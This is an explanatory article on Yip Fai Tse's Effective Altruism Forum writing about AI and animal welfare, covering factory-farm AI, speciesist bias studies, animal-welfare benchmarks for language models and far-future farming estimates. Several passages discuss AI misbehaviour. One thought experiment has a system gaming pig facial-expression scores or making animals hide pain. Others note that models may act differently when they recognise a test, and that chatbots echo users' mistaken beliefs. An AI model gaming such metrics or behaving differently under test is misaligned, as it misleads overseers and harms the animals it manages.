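# Yip Fai Tse's Effective Altruism Forum writing on AI and animal welfare

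## What research with Peter Singer did Tse bring to the Forum?

Yip Fai Tse, also written Tse Yip Fai, researches how artificial intelligence affects animals. He did much of his early work on the subject for Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher and author of *Animal Liberation* (1975), and began presenting it on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and the Forum is its main public discussion board. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma.

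Effective altruists divide the world's problems into cause areas, such as global poverty, animal welfare or the risks of advanced AI, and compare them by scale, neglectedness and tractability (how far extra work would help). Many of them are longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Browning and Veit (2022) observe in *Longtermism and Animals* that longtermist work has dealt mainly with future humans. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, want longtermism to cover all sentient beings, those that can have experiences such as pain and pleasure. Speciesism, a word modelled on racism and sexism, means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species.

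AI ethics and AI alignment, two related fields, come up throughout Tse's posts. AI ethics is the study of the moral questions raised by building and using AI systems. AI alignment is the work of making those systems pursue the goals or values people intend. If an AI system ran a chicken shed, an ethicist might ask whether anyone should sell such a system, while an alignment researcher might ask whether it would keep the birds healthy as instructed or merely produce good readings.

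### Tse's background and posts

Tse came to AI from animal advocacy and, by his own account, had no technical background in the field. He was China Strategy Consultant for the farmed-animal charity Mercy For Animals, according to the Foresight Institute's *Yip Fai, Tse*, and worked on research and strategy for its expansion in China and the rest of Asia. He also advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to effective altruism, on grants against factory farming, the intensive raising of animals, including fish and insects, for food or other uses. *Yip Fai*, a profile on the website of the UN telecommunications agency ITU, lists a 2021 Foresight fellowship in "Animal Ethics for Artificial Intelligence". He then worked for Singer as a contractor at Princeton. He is now a doctoral student in biomedical ethics at the National University of Singapore, according to Nautilus' *Tse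 Yip Fai*.

On the Forum he posts as Fai. His posts there run as follows.

| Date | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Late February or March 2022 | Re: Some thoughts on vegetarianism and veganism | Whether the diets of effective altruists matter |
| Soon afterwards, probably March 2022 | Why the expected numbers of farmed animals in the far future might be huge | Factory farming as a longtermist problem |
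| 12 July 2022 | AI ethics: the case for including animals | Link to the paper with Singer |
| About September 2022 | Could it be a (bad) lock-in to replace factory farming with alternative protein? | Plant-based and cultivated meat, and outcomes that are hard to reverse |
| Probably October 2022 | Philosophers speaking against the mistreatment of animals | The Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation |

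The far-future post carries a postscript dated 14 January 2022, which cannot be right. Tse described his reply on vegetarianism as his first post and promised the far-future one within ten days. In that reply, he responds to Ngo (2022), *Some thoughts on vegetarianism and veganism*, which went up on 14 February, and mentions as already online a paper that appeared on 22 February. The postscript most likely has the wrong month, and 14 March would fit.

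### The case against AI on factory farms

In *AI ethics*, Singer and Tse (2022) argue that AI ethics has to take animals into account because animals matter morally at least to some degree, AI systems affect them, and the effects are huge in scale and severe.

Singer and Tse's own view of the first premise is much stronger. They accept a principle of equal consideration of similar interests, which means that if a cut hurts an animal about as much as it would hurt a human, both have a similar interest in avoiding it, and those interests should count equally. (This doesn't imply that all lives matter equally, since some beings may have more at stake in continuing to live.) But they point out that the argument doesn't need this principle. By their figures, factory farms raise and kill more than 70 billion mammals and birds and nearly 100 billion fish a year. Even if an animal's pain counted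 for only a hundredth of a similar human pain, the total would matter as much as similar suffering in 1.7 billion people, and they consider the benefit to most consumers trivial. They add that some philosophers who firmly reject animal rights, including Roger Scruton, have also found factory farming indefensible.

Giving animals' interests a small weight does seem enough to make them a concern for AI ethics. It less clearly supports the paper's harsher claim that companies which make factory farming more resilient are acting unethically. That claim holds only if the suffering outweighs what people gain from cheap animal products, and someone who discounts animals very steeply, or doubts that fish feel much, could conclude that it doesn't.

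AI affects animals in several ways. Some systems are designed to deal with them, such as milking robots, or the drone that a New Zealand company was developing to find possums and drop poison for them. Self-driving cars hit animals by accident. Other programs affect animals indirectly. For example, software that predicts whether a chemical is toxic could spare some of the roughly 850,000 animals a year that laboratories in the European Union used for toxicity tests. The argument is mostly about farms, though, because most of the animals are there.

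Precision livestock farming is the industry's term for using sensors and machine learning to monitor and manage farmed animals. Cameras, microphones and other sensors pick up body temperature, sounds, weight and growth, along with visible parasites, ulcers and injuries. Machine-learning models relate these readings to rates of disease, death and growth. The system may recommend treatment, extra feed or killing. Some systems act on the animal directly, for instance by giving a grazing cow an electric shock at the edge of its permitted area, or by catching and separating fish. In 2022 Singer and Tse thought such systems would probably become popular, and perhaps standard, within a decade or two.

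Singer and Tse accept that AI systems could help farmed animals, as their makers might argue, but they argue that farmers in a competitive market would use the improvement to keep more animals. A camera that notices a lame or feverish pig early could shorten its suffering, and a machine would not abuse animals out of sadism, whereas undercover videos have shown some farm workers abusing them for no reason. But disease spreads quickly in a packed shed, so the risk of an outbreak limits how many animals a farmer can profitably keep there. If monitoring lowers that risk, the farmer can add more animals, even if stress and deaths increase.

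They returned to the argument in a Nautilus article, *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025), which explains more clearly than the 2022 paper why productivity is a poor sign of welfare. Hens can keep laying and cows can keep giving milk while overcrowding makes their lives miserable, so a system that monitors productivity will miss much of the harm. The article also gives evidence where the 2022 paper had only an inference from incentives. Some AI companies advertise to farmers that their products make it possible to house more animals per square metre.

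Singer and Tse also argue that if AI cuts the cost of feed, labour and animal deaths, animal products will get cheaper, people will buy more of them, and farms will breed more animals to meet the demand. AI can also help develop substitutes, and they describe companies that use machine learning to search for plant compounds that taste like animal products, or to understand how cells develop in cultivated meat. But those substitutes have to beat the price of farmed products, which AI may be pushing down. Singer and Tse consider this a larger problem than crowding because it could keep the industry going for longer than it would otherwise have lasted.

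The argument gives good reason to distrust the industry's claim, but less reason to be confident of the opposite one. The direction of each step is plausible, and the advertisements now provide at least some evidence for crowding. But neither version includes estimates of how far AI would lower the price of chicken or fish, how much more people would then buy, or how much welfare the monitoring would add per animal. Without those figures, one cannot say that the harm exceeds the gain. The crowding step also assumes that disease limits density. Where a law or a retailer's standard sets the limit instead, a better camera will not raise it, and the welfare benefit might survive.

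Singer and Tse want accountability for the harm AI systems do to animals. Since animals cannot complain to a developer, the two propose that AI systems detect and record this harm and report it outside the company, including to regulators and animal protection groups. They also propose unannounced audits of factory farms. In Nautilus, they write that automation might make accountability harder. Farm workers occasionally see something unbearable and tell an animal welfare organisation, which cannot happen on a farm with no workers. Britain's Animal Welfare Act also makes it an offence for "a person" to neglect an animal in their care, and it is unclear who that person would be if machines ran everything.

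### Speciesist bias in AI systems

AI can affect animals directly, through farm machinery, or more slowly, through the pictures and sentences it learns from. Tse's other paper from this period, *Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, 2022), deals with the slower route. It set out to show that machine learning picks up people's prejudices about animals in the same way as those about race or gender. Tse and Singer are co-authors, but others did most of the research. Thilo Hagendorff and Leonie Bossert, both at the University of Tübingen, had the idea, Hagendorff ran all the experiments, and Tse gave critical feedback.

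Most of the comparisons are between farmed animals and other animals, mainly pets. This is sensible because nearly everyone agrees that humans have special rights. A pig and a dog have similar capacities, so a system that treats them very differently is harder to defend.

The work on images began with ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures used to train many vision systems. Most of its pictures of hens and pigs show them in meadows, although the great majority of farmed hens and pigs live in crowded sheds. Hagendorff collected 100 pictures for each of four categories (free-range hens, factory-farmed hens, free-range pigs, factory-farmed pigs) and tested five ImageNet-trained models on them. All five did worse on the factory-farmed animals. Vision Transformer still did fairly well, while the gaps for the other four ranged from 21 to 46%. Hagendorff and colleagues infer that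 image search and image generators will probably keep showing people a pastoral picture of farming. Part of the gap may arise because photographs taken inside sheds are harder to read, though the researchers chose pictures in which the animal was clearly visible.

They first studied language through word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. In GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, words for farmed animals were closer to "ugly", "primitive" and "hate", while words for dogs, cats and parrots were closer to "cute" and "love". With a second method, Word2Vec, they measured how close three groups of six words were to twenty flattering adjectives, such as "friendly" and "intelligent". Words for humans were closest, followed by those for non-farmed animals and then farmed animals, whether the training text was Google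 News, Wikipedia or Twitter.

They then questioned GPT-3, at the time OpenAI's best-known language model. When asked what dogs are good for, it listed companionship, hunting, herding and protection. For pigs, it listed pork, bacon, ham and sausages. The prompt encouraged this to some extent, because Hagendorff had first shown the model four sample answers, and the one for sheep ended in "meat". In a different test that avoids this problem, they gave GPT-3 nine neutral sentences, each mentioning a farmed and a non-farmed animal (a dog and a pig play in a meadow, for example), and asked which one should be confined, which is slaughtered and which looks ugly. Of the 27 answers, 18 named only the farmed animal and one named only the non-farmed animal. Delphi, a system trained on people's moral judgements, showed a similar pattern.

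The study is weakest on recommender systems, which choose what people see in shops, searches and news feeds, because companies keep these systems secret and Hagendorff and colleagues could not test any. They conjecture that a search for "animal charities" leads to groups that help cats and dogs, that a clothes shop will suggest more leather to someone who has bought it there, and that posts fitting ordinary attitudes to meat will get more clicks and so spread further.

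*Speciesist bias in AI* applies an awkward standard. It acknowledges that a model linking pigs with slaughter describes the world correctly, but argues that language systems should reflect the world as it ought to be. For images it calls for the reverse, more pictures of the world as it is, because pictures of farmed animals in meadows flatter the industry. Both demands serve the same moral aim, but that aim has to come from animal ethics, not from measuring bias. The computer scientist Oggie Arandelovic was much harsher in a peer-reviewed comment, *Apropos of "Speciesist bias in AI"*, which called the analysis itself prejudicial, with poorly conceived assumptions and reasoning that lacked rigour.

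These results describe models from 2022 and earlier, and later systems behave differently. In October 2023 Singer and Tse asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 to analyse the ethics of a sentence in which a farmer named John poisons his neighbour's animals. When the animals were chickens, pigs, cows, horses, fish or shrimps, the two OpenAI models usually discussed the wrong to the neighbour and left out the animals, and Claude 2 did only slightly better. Singer and Tse report in Nautilus that by November 2025 ChatGPT listed the suffering and death of the fish among the ethical issues. They also asked GPT-5.1 at least ten times for the world's ten most pressing ethical issues. Animal welfare or cruelty made the list six times out of ten, though never in the top three. The models would still readily explain how to cook any animal except a cat or a dog.

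This is encouraging from their point of view, but the evidence is thin and a year old. Singer and Tse tested only two companies' models with a handful of prompts, and the wording of the poisoning question changed slightly between the two dates. National Review's *Peter Singer Decries AI "Speciesism"* (2025) attacked the premise that there was anything to fix and called the idea of speciesism misanthropic.

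Researchers have since built more systematic tests, including the Animal Harm Benchmark, which Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* describes as the first tool of its kind. It goes beyond word associations to assess how a model's text might affect animal welfare. Part of the worry behind it is that chatbots tend to agree with users, so they may repeat a user's mistaken belief about animals in an authoritative tone.

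### What Forum readers made of it

Tse posted a link to the *AI ethics* paper on 12 July 2022, within a week of its publication. In a short note with the link, Tse (2022) hoped that AI ethicists would start to care about animals, and added that the subject also mattered to AI alignment. The post reached 82 karma, a respectable score, though lower than the 195 that Ngo's post on diet had reached.

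Only three readers commented on it in eleven months. Paolo Bova wrote that AI ethics had been missing exactly this, and picked out the passages on self-driving cars and on the guilt of companies that help sustain factory farming. Another reader, Shaileen, named two more firms building farm AI, Innovent Technology for pigs and CattleEye for dairy cows, and offered to help. Tse suggested that they talk in private. In June 2023, Vasco Grilo wondered whether a group that evaluates AI models should test how much weight the models give to animals' interests, and emailed the group's head to ask.

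None of the three questioned the farm argument or pointed out its gaps, such as the missing price estimates and the assumption that disease sets the limit on crowding. Outside the Forum, Faunalytics' *Bringing Animals Into AI Ethics* summarized the paper sympathetically for animal advocates but described it as largely theoretical.

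## Should AI be aligned with animals as well as humans?

When Tse linked to the paper, he said it also mattered to AI alignment, though he and Singer had barely discussed alignment in it. He had explained why a few months earlier in his reply to Ngo, arguing that alignment researchers choose whose interests an AI system will serve and can choose humans alone. His example was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes machines designed only to satisfy human preferences, which they would learn mainly by observing what people do. Animals would then count only as much as humans care about them. That could still help them, since most people dislike cruelty when they see it. But if people prefer cheap chicken to healthy chickens, nothing else in the machine's objective would protect the birds.

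### Researchers' values and diets

Since Ngo's post was about diet, Tse tried to connect diet to AI alignment. In several alignment methods, an AI infers human values from evidence about people, and Tse found it hard to believe that alignment researchers would have only average influence over what it infers. Researchers also decide which of a model's faults to fix, and someone who sees nothing wrong with its attitude to pigs probably won't try to change it.

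Tse thought diet shapes people's values and also signals them, both to other people and to AI. He believed his own diet had kept him thinking about animals, and that if he ate meat, he would probably never have worried about a vision system that links the word "chicken" more with cooked chicken than with living birds.

He admitted that much of this was speculative, that he had no background in AI, and that he was likely to be wrong. He ended by asking for guidance on how an advanced AI might infer values from diets. He defended the argument by appealing to expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability, so even a small chance that diet matters could be important if enough animals are at stake. But he gave no estimate of that chance, and the two routes are not equally plausible. Researchers' choices about what to fix probably do matter, whatever the researchers eat.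 The route through training data looks weak, since he reckoned that AI researchers produce only a minuscule share of it. The three comments on the post were about eating beef instead of chicken, and none took up the argument about AI.

### A system that makes pigs look happy

Even researchers who wanted an AI system to serve animals would find it hard to specify what that means. Tse's best example, from another Forum comment, is systems that score the mental states of farmed or zoo animals.

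Welfare experts first decide which facial expressions count as positive in a pig. People label examples accordingly, and a model learns to predict the labels. Later, a company lets the system control the pigs' surroundings and tells it to maximise positive expressions. Nobody has measured how a pig feels at any stage, so the system can succeed by producing the expressions without the welfare. Tse compared this to a standard thought experiment in alignment, in which a superintelligent AI told to make people smile takes control of their facial muscles. He thought a sufficiently sophisticated system could actually do something similar on a farm. If told to minimise negative expressions, it might find ways to make the animals hide their pain. (He doubted that companies would really aim for the most welfare possible. He expected them to settle for whatever satisfied the law and their commercial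 needs.)

Two things can go wrong. First, the labels may not match the animals' real interests, because the experts are mistaken about what a contented pig looks like or the labellers have a stake in the industry. Even a perfectly obedient system would then fail the pigs. Second, the labels may be right about every picture, but the AI may find a way to score well that none of the pictures covered, such as giving the pigs a drug that relaxes their faces. Ordinary alignment research addresses the second problem but does little for the first. Tse added that there might be a third problem if training left the system with a goal of its own.

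People can switch off a machine that is hurting them, and the machine can learn from this, but animals usually can't switch it off. As a partial remedy, Singer and Tse's paper proposes assessing animals' welfare by combining their sounds, expressions and movements with heart rate, hormone levels and perhaps neural activity, and leaving the final assessment to independent experts instead of farm owners. This would make cheating harder, since a system would have to fake several measures at once, but someone would still have to decide what each measure, such as a pig's hormone level, means for the animal.

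Tse applied the same point to projects that try to decode animal sounds. A model can sort rats' calls into groups without anyone labelling them, and he saw huge potential in this. But researchers still have to decide what each group means. If one pattern occurs whenever the rats go unfed, researchers may translate it as "hungry" when it means "feed me", or even "hangry". That mistake would be harmless, since food is the right response in each case. The problem is more serious for states with no obvious trigger, such as boredom or chronic pain.

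A commenter on *Steering AI to care for animals, and soon*, a 2022 Forum post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, argued that what animals care about depends on how they perceive their surroundings, which humans often misunderstand. An AI that cared about animals just as humans do would inherit these misunderstandings. Tse agreed and said he would research the question with Singer over the following year.

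### Learning ethics from the majority

The paper discusses two ways an AI system might get its moral views. Designers can write principles into it, or they can reward behaviour that people approve of. Singer and Tse expect both methods to reproduce ordinary attitudes to animals, because commercial designers will probably follow mainstream values and the people who judge the behaviour mostly share them. They criticise a 2018 conference paper by Wu and Lin, who assumed that most humans behave ethically under normal circumstances. Singer and Tse reject this assumption where animals are concerned, because most people buy factory-farmed products when these are available and affordable, and Singer and Tse think this causes unnecessary harm.

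Delphi, the moral-judgement system that also appeared in the bias study, was trained on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. When Singer and Tse queried it, it classed eating chickens, fish, shrimps or crabs as okay but eating cats or dogs as wrong. It classed killing a dog, a cat or, to their surprise, a fish as wrong, but killing a chicken, pig, cow or shrimp as okay. Its developers had worked to make it less racist and sexist, but Singer and Tse had yet to see any effort to make it less speciesist. They concluded that nobody should use it as a model for building ethics into AI.

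The comparison with racism and sexism is a good one. Developers who correct those prejudices have already decided not to copy everything people say, so they can't defend a model's attitude to pigs just by saying it is common. There is far less agreement about animals than about racism, though. Singer and Tse want a basis for ethics that is "broader and more universal" than present views, but don't explain how a developer would find one or why users who disagree should accept it.

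### The exchange on LessWrong

The audience on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, was more sceptical of the paper. One reader asked how it was relevant to alignment at all. The reader wrote that it did not address the field's core concerns and left out the most significant effect misaligned AI would have on animals, which is their total extinction.

Tse replied that he and Singer had avoided alignment and other futuristic topics to suit the AI ethics field and their funders, two centres at Princeton. But he argued that if AI affects animals and those effects matter, there might be a case for broadening alignment to include all sentient beings. He did not consider an AI aligned if it served only humans. He also thought that most animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, so extinction could be good for them. He even found it plausible, though far from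 certain, that an AI which wiped out all non-human animals would count as aligned. But he thought a misaligned AI could have a larger effect than extinction, by creating far more suffering than the huge amount extinction would remove.

The reader found the broader goal uncontroversial and expected most people working on alignment to want a good outcome to represent the interests of all moral patients (beings whose interests matter morally), perhaps including aliens. The reader thought extinction would be bad for animals compared with a future in which an aligned AI looked after them, though it might be better than the present, given factory farming. The reader accepted that misaligned AI could create suffering but did not think suffering on an astronomical scale was likely.

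They shared a goal but disagreed about the likely outcomes. Tse gave no argument in the thread for his claim that most animals' lives are net negative. That claim depends heavily on small wild animals, many of which die soon after birth, and on whether they feel much at all. His comparison between extinction and new suffering also needs probabilities. If misaligned AI might create ten times as much suffering as extinction would remove, the new suffering matters more in expectation only if it is more than a tenth as likely as extinction.

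Researchers' good intentions also do not guarantee that their methods will include animals. A commenter on *Steering AI to care for animals, and soon* doubted that any AI safety agreement would leave animals out, and thought an AI that could read everything would work out that "good" covers all sentient beings. Tse answered that the University of Montreal's was the only public statement of AI principles that mentioned all sentient beings. He expected that even principles written by effective altruists would probably not include animals explicitly. He added that humans are sentient too, and that this alone has not made them care about other sentient beings. He seems right, because a system can understand an argument for including animals without acting on it.

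### Would concern for animals make AI less predictable?

Another commenter on Critch's post, whom Tse calls Cate, worried that an AI rewarded for improving animal welfare would behave much less predictably towards humans. Tse thought this was probably correct, at least if "predictable" meant predictable to humans. A self-driving car that tried to avoid animals would cost more and might frighten passengers by braking hard for a rat. But he wrote that people may have to accept this if most of the welfare at stake belongs to animals. He also thought the danger was small in practice. Cars that ignored animals would be cheaper and safer for humans, so companies were more likely to make AI too human-centred than not human-centred enough.

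The car example shows that protecting animals has drawbacks, but not that it makes an AI unpredictable. A car that followed a rule such as "brake for anything larger than a rat if nobody is close behind" would be quite easy to predict. Cate's worry applies better to a powerful system instructed broadly to improve animal welfare, which might do so in ways nobody foresaw. Market pressure offers little reassurance about such a system, especially if it escapes its makers' control.

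In the paper, Singer and Tse cite an estimate that vehicles kill 89 to 340 million birds a year on US roads. AI drivers may eventually detect animals earlier and react faster, and Singer and Tse consider it indefensible not to use this ability where the burden on humans is small. They think a self-driving car should refuse to drive during crab migrations on Christmas Island, when a short trip can crush hundreds of crabs. Yet they concede that few people would buy a car that refused to take them where they wanted to go, so ethical manufacturers might lose customers to less ethical ones. They therefore recommend starting with animals that are easy to identify.

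*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a study of training on example answers, provides a little evidence on predictability in language models. Researchers trained a model to give animal suffering real weight where animals were relevant, and it still answered coding and science questions normally. This suggests that concern for animals needn't affect everything a chatbot does, but it is weak evidence of how a powerful system would behave when acting on its own.

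### Testing models' concern for animals

When Vasco Grilo commented on Singer and Tse's paper in 2023, he was thinking of ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Tse helped build a test of models' concern for animals.

Ghose, Tse and colleagues (2024), in *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI*, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 with 24 questions and requests about each of 17 animals. Each model answered from eight viewpoints, including its default, various ethical theories and public opinion, for a total of 3,264 answers per model. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 0 to 100, once for truthfulness about how people treat the animal and once for consideration of the animal's perspective. GPT-4's answers from the viewpoint of public opinion averaged 92 on consideration for dogs, 45 for pigs and 23 for shrimps. Claude 2.1 called it unethical to eat chickens but supplied chicken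 recipes when asked.

Ghose and colleagues call this a proof of concept and warn against treating the scores as validated. The method also has the problem Tse had described for farms, because it substitutes a language model's estimate of what a shrimp wants for the shrimp's actual preferences.

Later tests found that models classify statements as speciesist much more often than they classify them as wrong. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified statements about fur as wrong more often than statements about meat, a distinction many people in Western countries also make. The test counts "morally wrong" as the correct answer for every statement, so a low score partly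 reflects agreement with ordinary morality.

Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* assesses 13 aspects of a model's reasoning, including whether it acknowledges sentience and admits uncertainty. Later papers, such as *Assert, don't describe* (2026), call this revision of the Animal Harm Benchmark ANIMA. It has 26 questions, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026). On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.72, Grok-4-fast 0.704 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.65. A small Llama model's score rose from 0.555 to 0.723 after Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML) added 3,000 synthetic items to the model's training data. This supports Tse's point that developers' choices matter, but CaML also helped develop the benchmark, and its training material may have suited the test unusually well.

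The marking is also disputed. An AI judge failed an answer that prioritised saving a wild boar over a farmed pig because wild boars matter more to their ecosystem. A Forum commenter couldn't see why this was prejudiced, but one of the benchmark's developers defended the mark. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark (ANIMA)* calls the benchmark pioneering and valuable in practice, but says it needs better calibration.

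Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stated values, revealed habits* argues that this and the artificial simplicity of the questions probably invalidate the first generation of animal welfare benchmarks. Two tests from 2026 are designed to be more realistic.

For the first, Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, ran 1,088 conversations with each of seven models. A conversation might begin with a farmer's question about when to separate calves from their mothers. The user then asks directly about welfare and pushes back for three turns, for instance by saying that higher standards would ruin farmers. Claude Opus 4.7 held to its position best, scoring 0.760 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.664. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came last with 0.309. Models defended pets most firmly, followed by wild animals, farmed animals and, least firmly, invertebrates.

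These scores should be read with caution. The three human experts who checked a sample barely agreed with one another, and the AI judge's scores were on average 0.27 higher than theirs. The scoring also rewards a model for keeping its position, so one that changed its position in response to a reasonable doubt about insect sentience would lose points.

In the second test, *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5, which had come second in the conversation test, avoided it only 19% of the time. But the researchers had deliberately made a harmful option the closest match to each request. Someone who asks for an authentic spectacle in Seville may well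 want a bullfight, and without knowing what human agents would book, one can't tell how much of the result reflects indifference to animals rather than ordinary customer service.

Every model improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points, when the instructions said the agent's employer favours trips that are good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%. So the models could take animals into account, but they mostly did so when the company deploying them said it cared.

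Developers can also state such a value for all uses of a model. In another test, reported in Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored best, although its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had scored worst. The testers believe this reflects an explicit line about not harming animals in the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide the newer model's behaviour. That's plausible, but companies change many things between versions, and the testers did not isolate the effect of that line. According to Brazilek and colleagues, the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists risk to non-human welfare as a systemic risk, though it doesn't require any particular test. Even with such written rules, Faunalytics reports, models often fail to consider animal suffering unless the user brings it up.

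## Could factory farming last into the far future?

Tse's interest in alignment assumes that people will still be farming animals when AI is much more powerful than it is now. Many longtermists doubted this. In about a dozen discussions, Tse had heard that factory farming was a short-term problem because it wastes energy and something more efficient, especially cultivated meat, would replace it. He also quoted an early version of *Factory farming*, an 80,000 Hours profile for people choosing careers, which rated the problem's scale as small compared with that of issues affecting future generations.

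In his far-future post, Tse replied that nobody could be so sure. Longtermists argue that even a 5% chance of humanity lasting ten million generations gives an expected 500,000 generations, which is enough to make the future important. Tse wanted them to apply the same reasoning to animals and give great weight to a small chance of farming on a cosmic scale.

### The estimate

Tse started from the lowest available figures for recent years: about 80 billion farmed land vertebrates, 92 billion fish, 260 billion shrimps and a trillion insects slaughtered annually. He divided these by the 2017 human population and multiplied by a life expectancy of 72 years to get roughly 1,600 vertebrates and 12,000 invertebrates per human lifetime.

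He then multiplied by the number of future humans, by his guess at the most likely amount of farming per person as a share of the 2017 level, and by his guess at the probability of that amount. For vertebrates in a civilisation that fills the solar system, he guessed a tenth of the 2017 level and gave this a 10% chance. A tenth of a tenth is 1%, so the expected number falls from 1,600 to 16 per human life. With 5 × 10²⁵ human lives, that makes 8 × 10²⁶ vertebrates. Tse's table has 8 × 10²⁷, ten times too many. The figures below correct this and add the number of animals per human life.

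| Where humans live | Human lives | Farmed vertebrates | Farmed invertebrates | Vertebrates and invertebrates per human life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 240 and 6,000 |
| Solar system | 5 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁸ | 16 and 1,200 |
| Milky Way | 2.5 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 7.5 × 10³⁶ | 8 and 300 |
| All reachable galaxies | 5 × 10⁴⁵ | 4 × 10⁴⁵ | 3 × 10⁴⁷ | 0.8 and 60 |

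Tse's explanation and table also disagree on the chance that invertebrate farming on Earth stays at its 2017 level. The explanation gives 30%, while the table uses 50%. With 30%, the Earth total for invertebrates would be about 4 × 10¹⁷. Neither this slip nor the previous one matters much compared with his guesses, for which he gave reasons but no calculation.

The human figures are a bigger problem. Tse credited them to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and described them as already allowing for the chance that humans settle space. They almost certainly come from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), a report for another Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute. Newberry assumes 11 billion lives a century for a million years on Earth, which gives exactly Tse's 1.1 × 10¹⁴. But the space figures are conditional. They estimate how many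 biological humans would live if humanity did settle the solar system or the galaxy, and Newberry asks readers to supply their own probability that it will. (Tse's three space figures are also each a tenth of what Newberry's populations and durations give when multiplied, perhaps because he used an earlier draft.)

Tse's space totals need to be multiplied by the chance of settlement to give expected numbers. Newberry gives the example of a very sceptical reader who puts that chance at one in 10,000 for the solar system. That would cut the expected number of vertebrates there to 8 × 10²², which is about three million times the total for Earth, so the expected numbers might still be huge.

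But Tse went further and concluded that longtermists have at least as much reason to worry about future farmed animals as about future humans. The size of the future doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies the numbers of animals and humans alike. Only the number of animals per human matters, and by Tse's own guesses it shrinks as civilisation spreads. Across all reachable galaxies, there would be 60 farmed invertebrates and less than one farmed vertebrate per human life. For the animals to matter as much as the humans, each shrimp or insect would have to count for about a sixtieth of a person.

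Tse also counts deaths, which makes the animal total larger relative to the human one, because most farmed animals live for weeks or months and humans live for decades. The effect is largest for invertebrates. In the mid-point projections of *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*, they make up 95% of the farmed animals slaughtered that year but only three-quarters of those alive at any time.

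One commenter wanted Tse to weight the animals, for instance by their number of neurons, because giving every mind equal weight could make the result depend entirely on insect larvae. Tse found neuron counts implausible as a measure. He wrote that human infants have more neurons than adults, some animals have more than humans, and the world's nematode worms have more in total than all of humanity. He added that people differ greatly in how much pain they feel, with no sign that neuron counts explain the difference. He preferred to give the numbers of animals and let readers choose the weights.

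His doubts have some support. Adam Shriver, in a 2022 report for the research group Rethink Priorities, found no good evidence that neuron counts reliably predict the capacities relevant to welfare. But in a later Forum discussion of longtermism and animals, a commenter pointed out that the group's more recent estimates of how much different species can feel track neuron counts fairly closely. Tse can reject one set of weights, but he needs another to make his comparison with humans.

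### Why farming might persist

Tse thought people who expected factory farming to disappear were picturing cows, pigs and chickens. Fish and insects need less feed, produce less manure and, as far as he knew, carry less risk of starting a pandemic. A chicken eats 1.7 to 2 kilograms of feed for each kilogram it gains, while some fish and invertebrates eat less than one.

A commenter objected that no animal can create mass. Tse explained that the ratio compares fairly dry feed with wet flesh, and that an animal always eats more calories and protein than it yields. This weakens the argument against substitutes, because a ratio below one does not mean that a fish farm produces more food than it uses. PabloAMC, a Forum user who works in quantum computing, made a similar calculation for chickens in 2026. A chicken turns only about a third of the protein in its feed into edible protein, so cultivated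 chicken could in principle cost as little as a third as much as farmed chicken. The gap may be narrower for the most efficient fish and insects, so Tse's doubt is better founded for them. Tse added that cells need a lot of energy to build ordered tissue, which living animals do quite efficiently.

People also farm animals for silk, fur, pigments, medical supplies, experiments and pets, and better protein would not replace these uses. Tse worried most about growing human organs in pigs or other animals. Because of this possibility alone, he doubled his probability of vertebrate farming on Earth and multiplied his probability for space by five. Organ growing is a reason to expect some farming, but it hardly justifies the quantities he assumed. A tenth of the 2017 level is 160 vertebrates per human lifetime, far more than a person would need for organs.

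Ornamental fish fit his figures better. China produced 5.35 billion of them in 2018, about four for each person in the country. Tse thought there was more than a 20% chance that people in the long run would each raise at least one a year. A 20% chance of one fish a year gives an expected total of about 14 fish over a 72-year life, nearly all of the 16 vertebrates he expected per person in the solar system.

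He also expected farms to keep getting more efficient, through AI that lowers their costs and through breeding, which has doubled the growth rate of broiler chickens since the 1950s. And inefficient products can survive because people like them. Silk takes far more time and energy to produce than most fibres, yet demand grew as people became richer. By his estimate, the industry kills about three silkworms a year for every person on Earth.

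### Farms in space

Tse's most important reason for thinking factory farming could last was that plans for settling space include farming animals. In 1974 the physicist Gerard O'Neill designed space colonies whose protein would come largely from poultry and pork. Thomas Heppenheimer's *Colonies in Space* (1977) described raising fish, rabbits, sheep and hens. Cultivated meat was barely an idea then, so Tse also looked for newer plans. A food competition run by the American and Canadian space agencies had given awards to four insect projects and a fish project. The European Space Agency was studying whether fish eggs could survive a trip to the Moon and supply a farm there, and the geologist Kevin Cannon proposed feeding a million people on Mars partly with insects.

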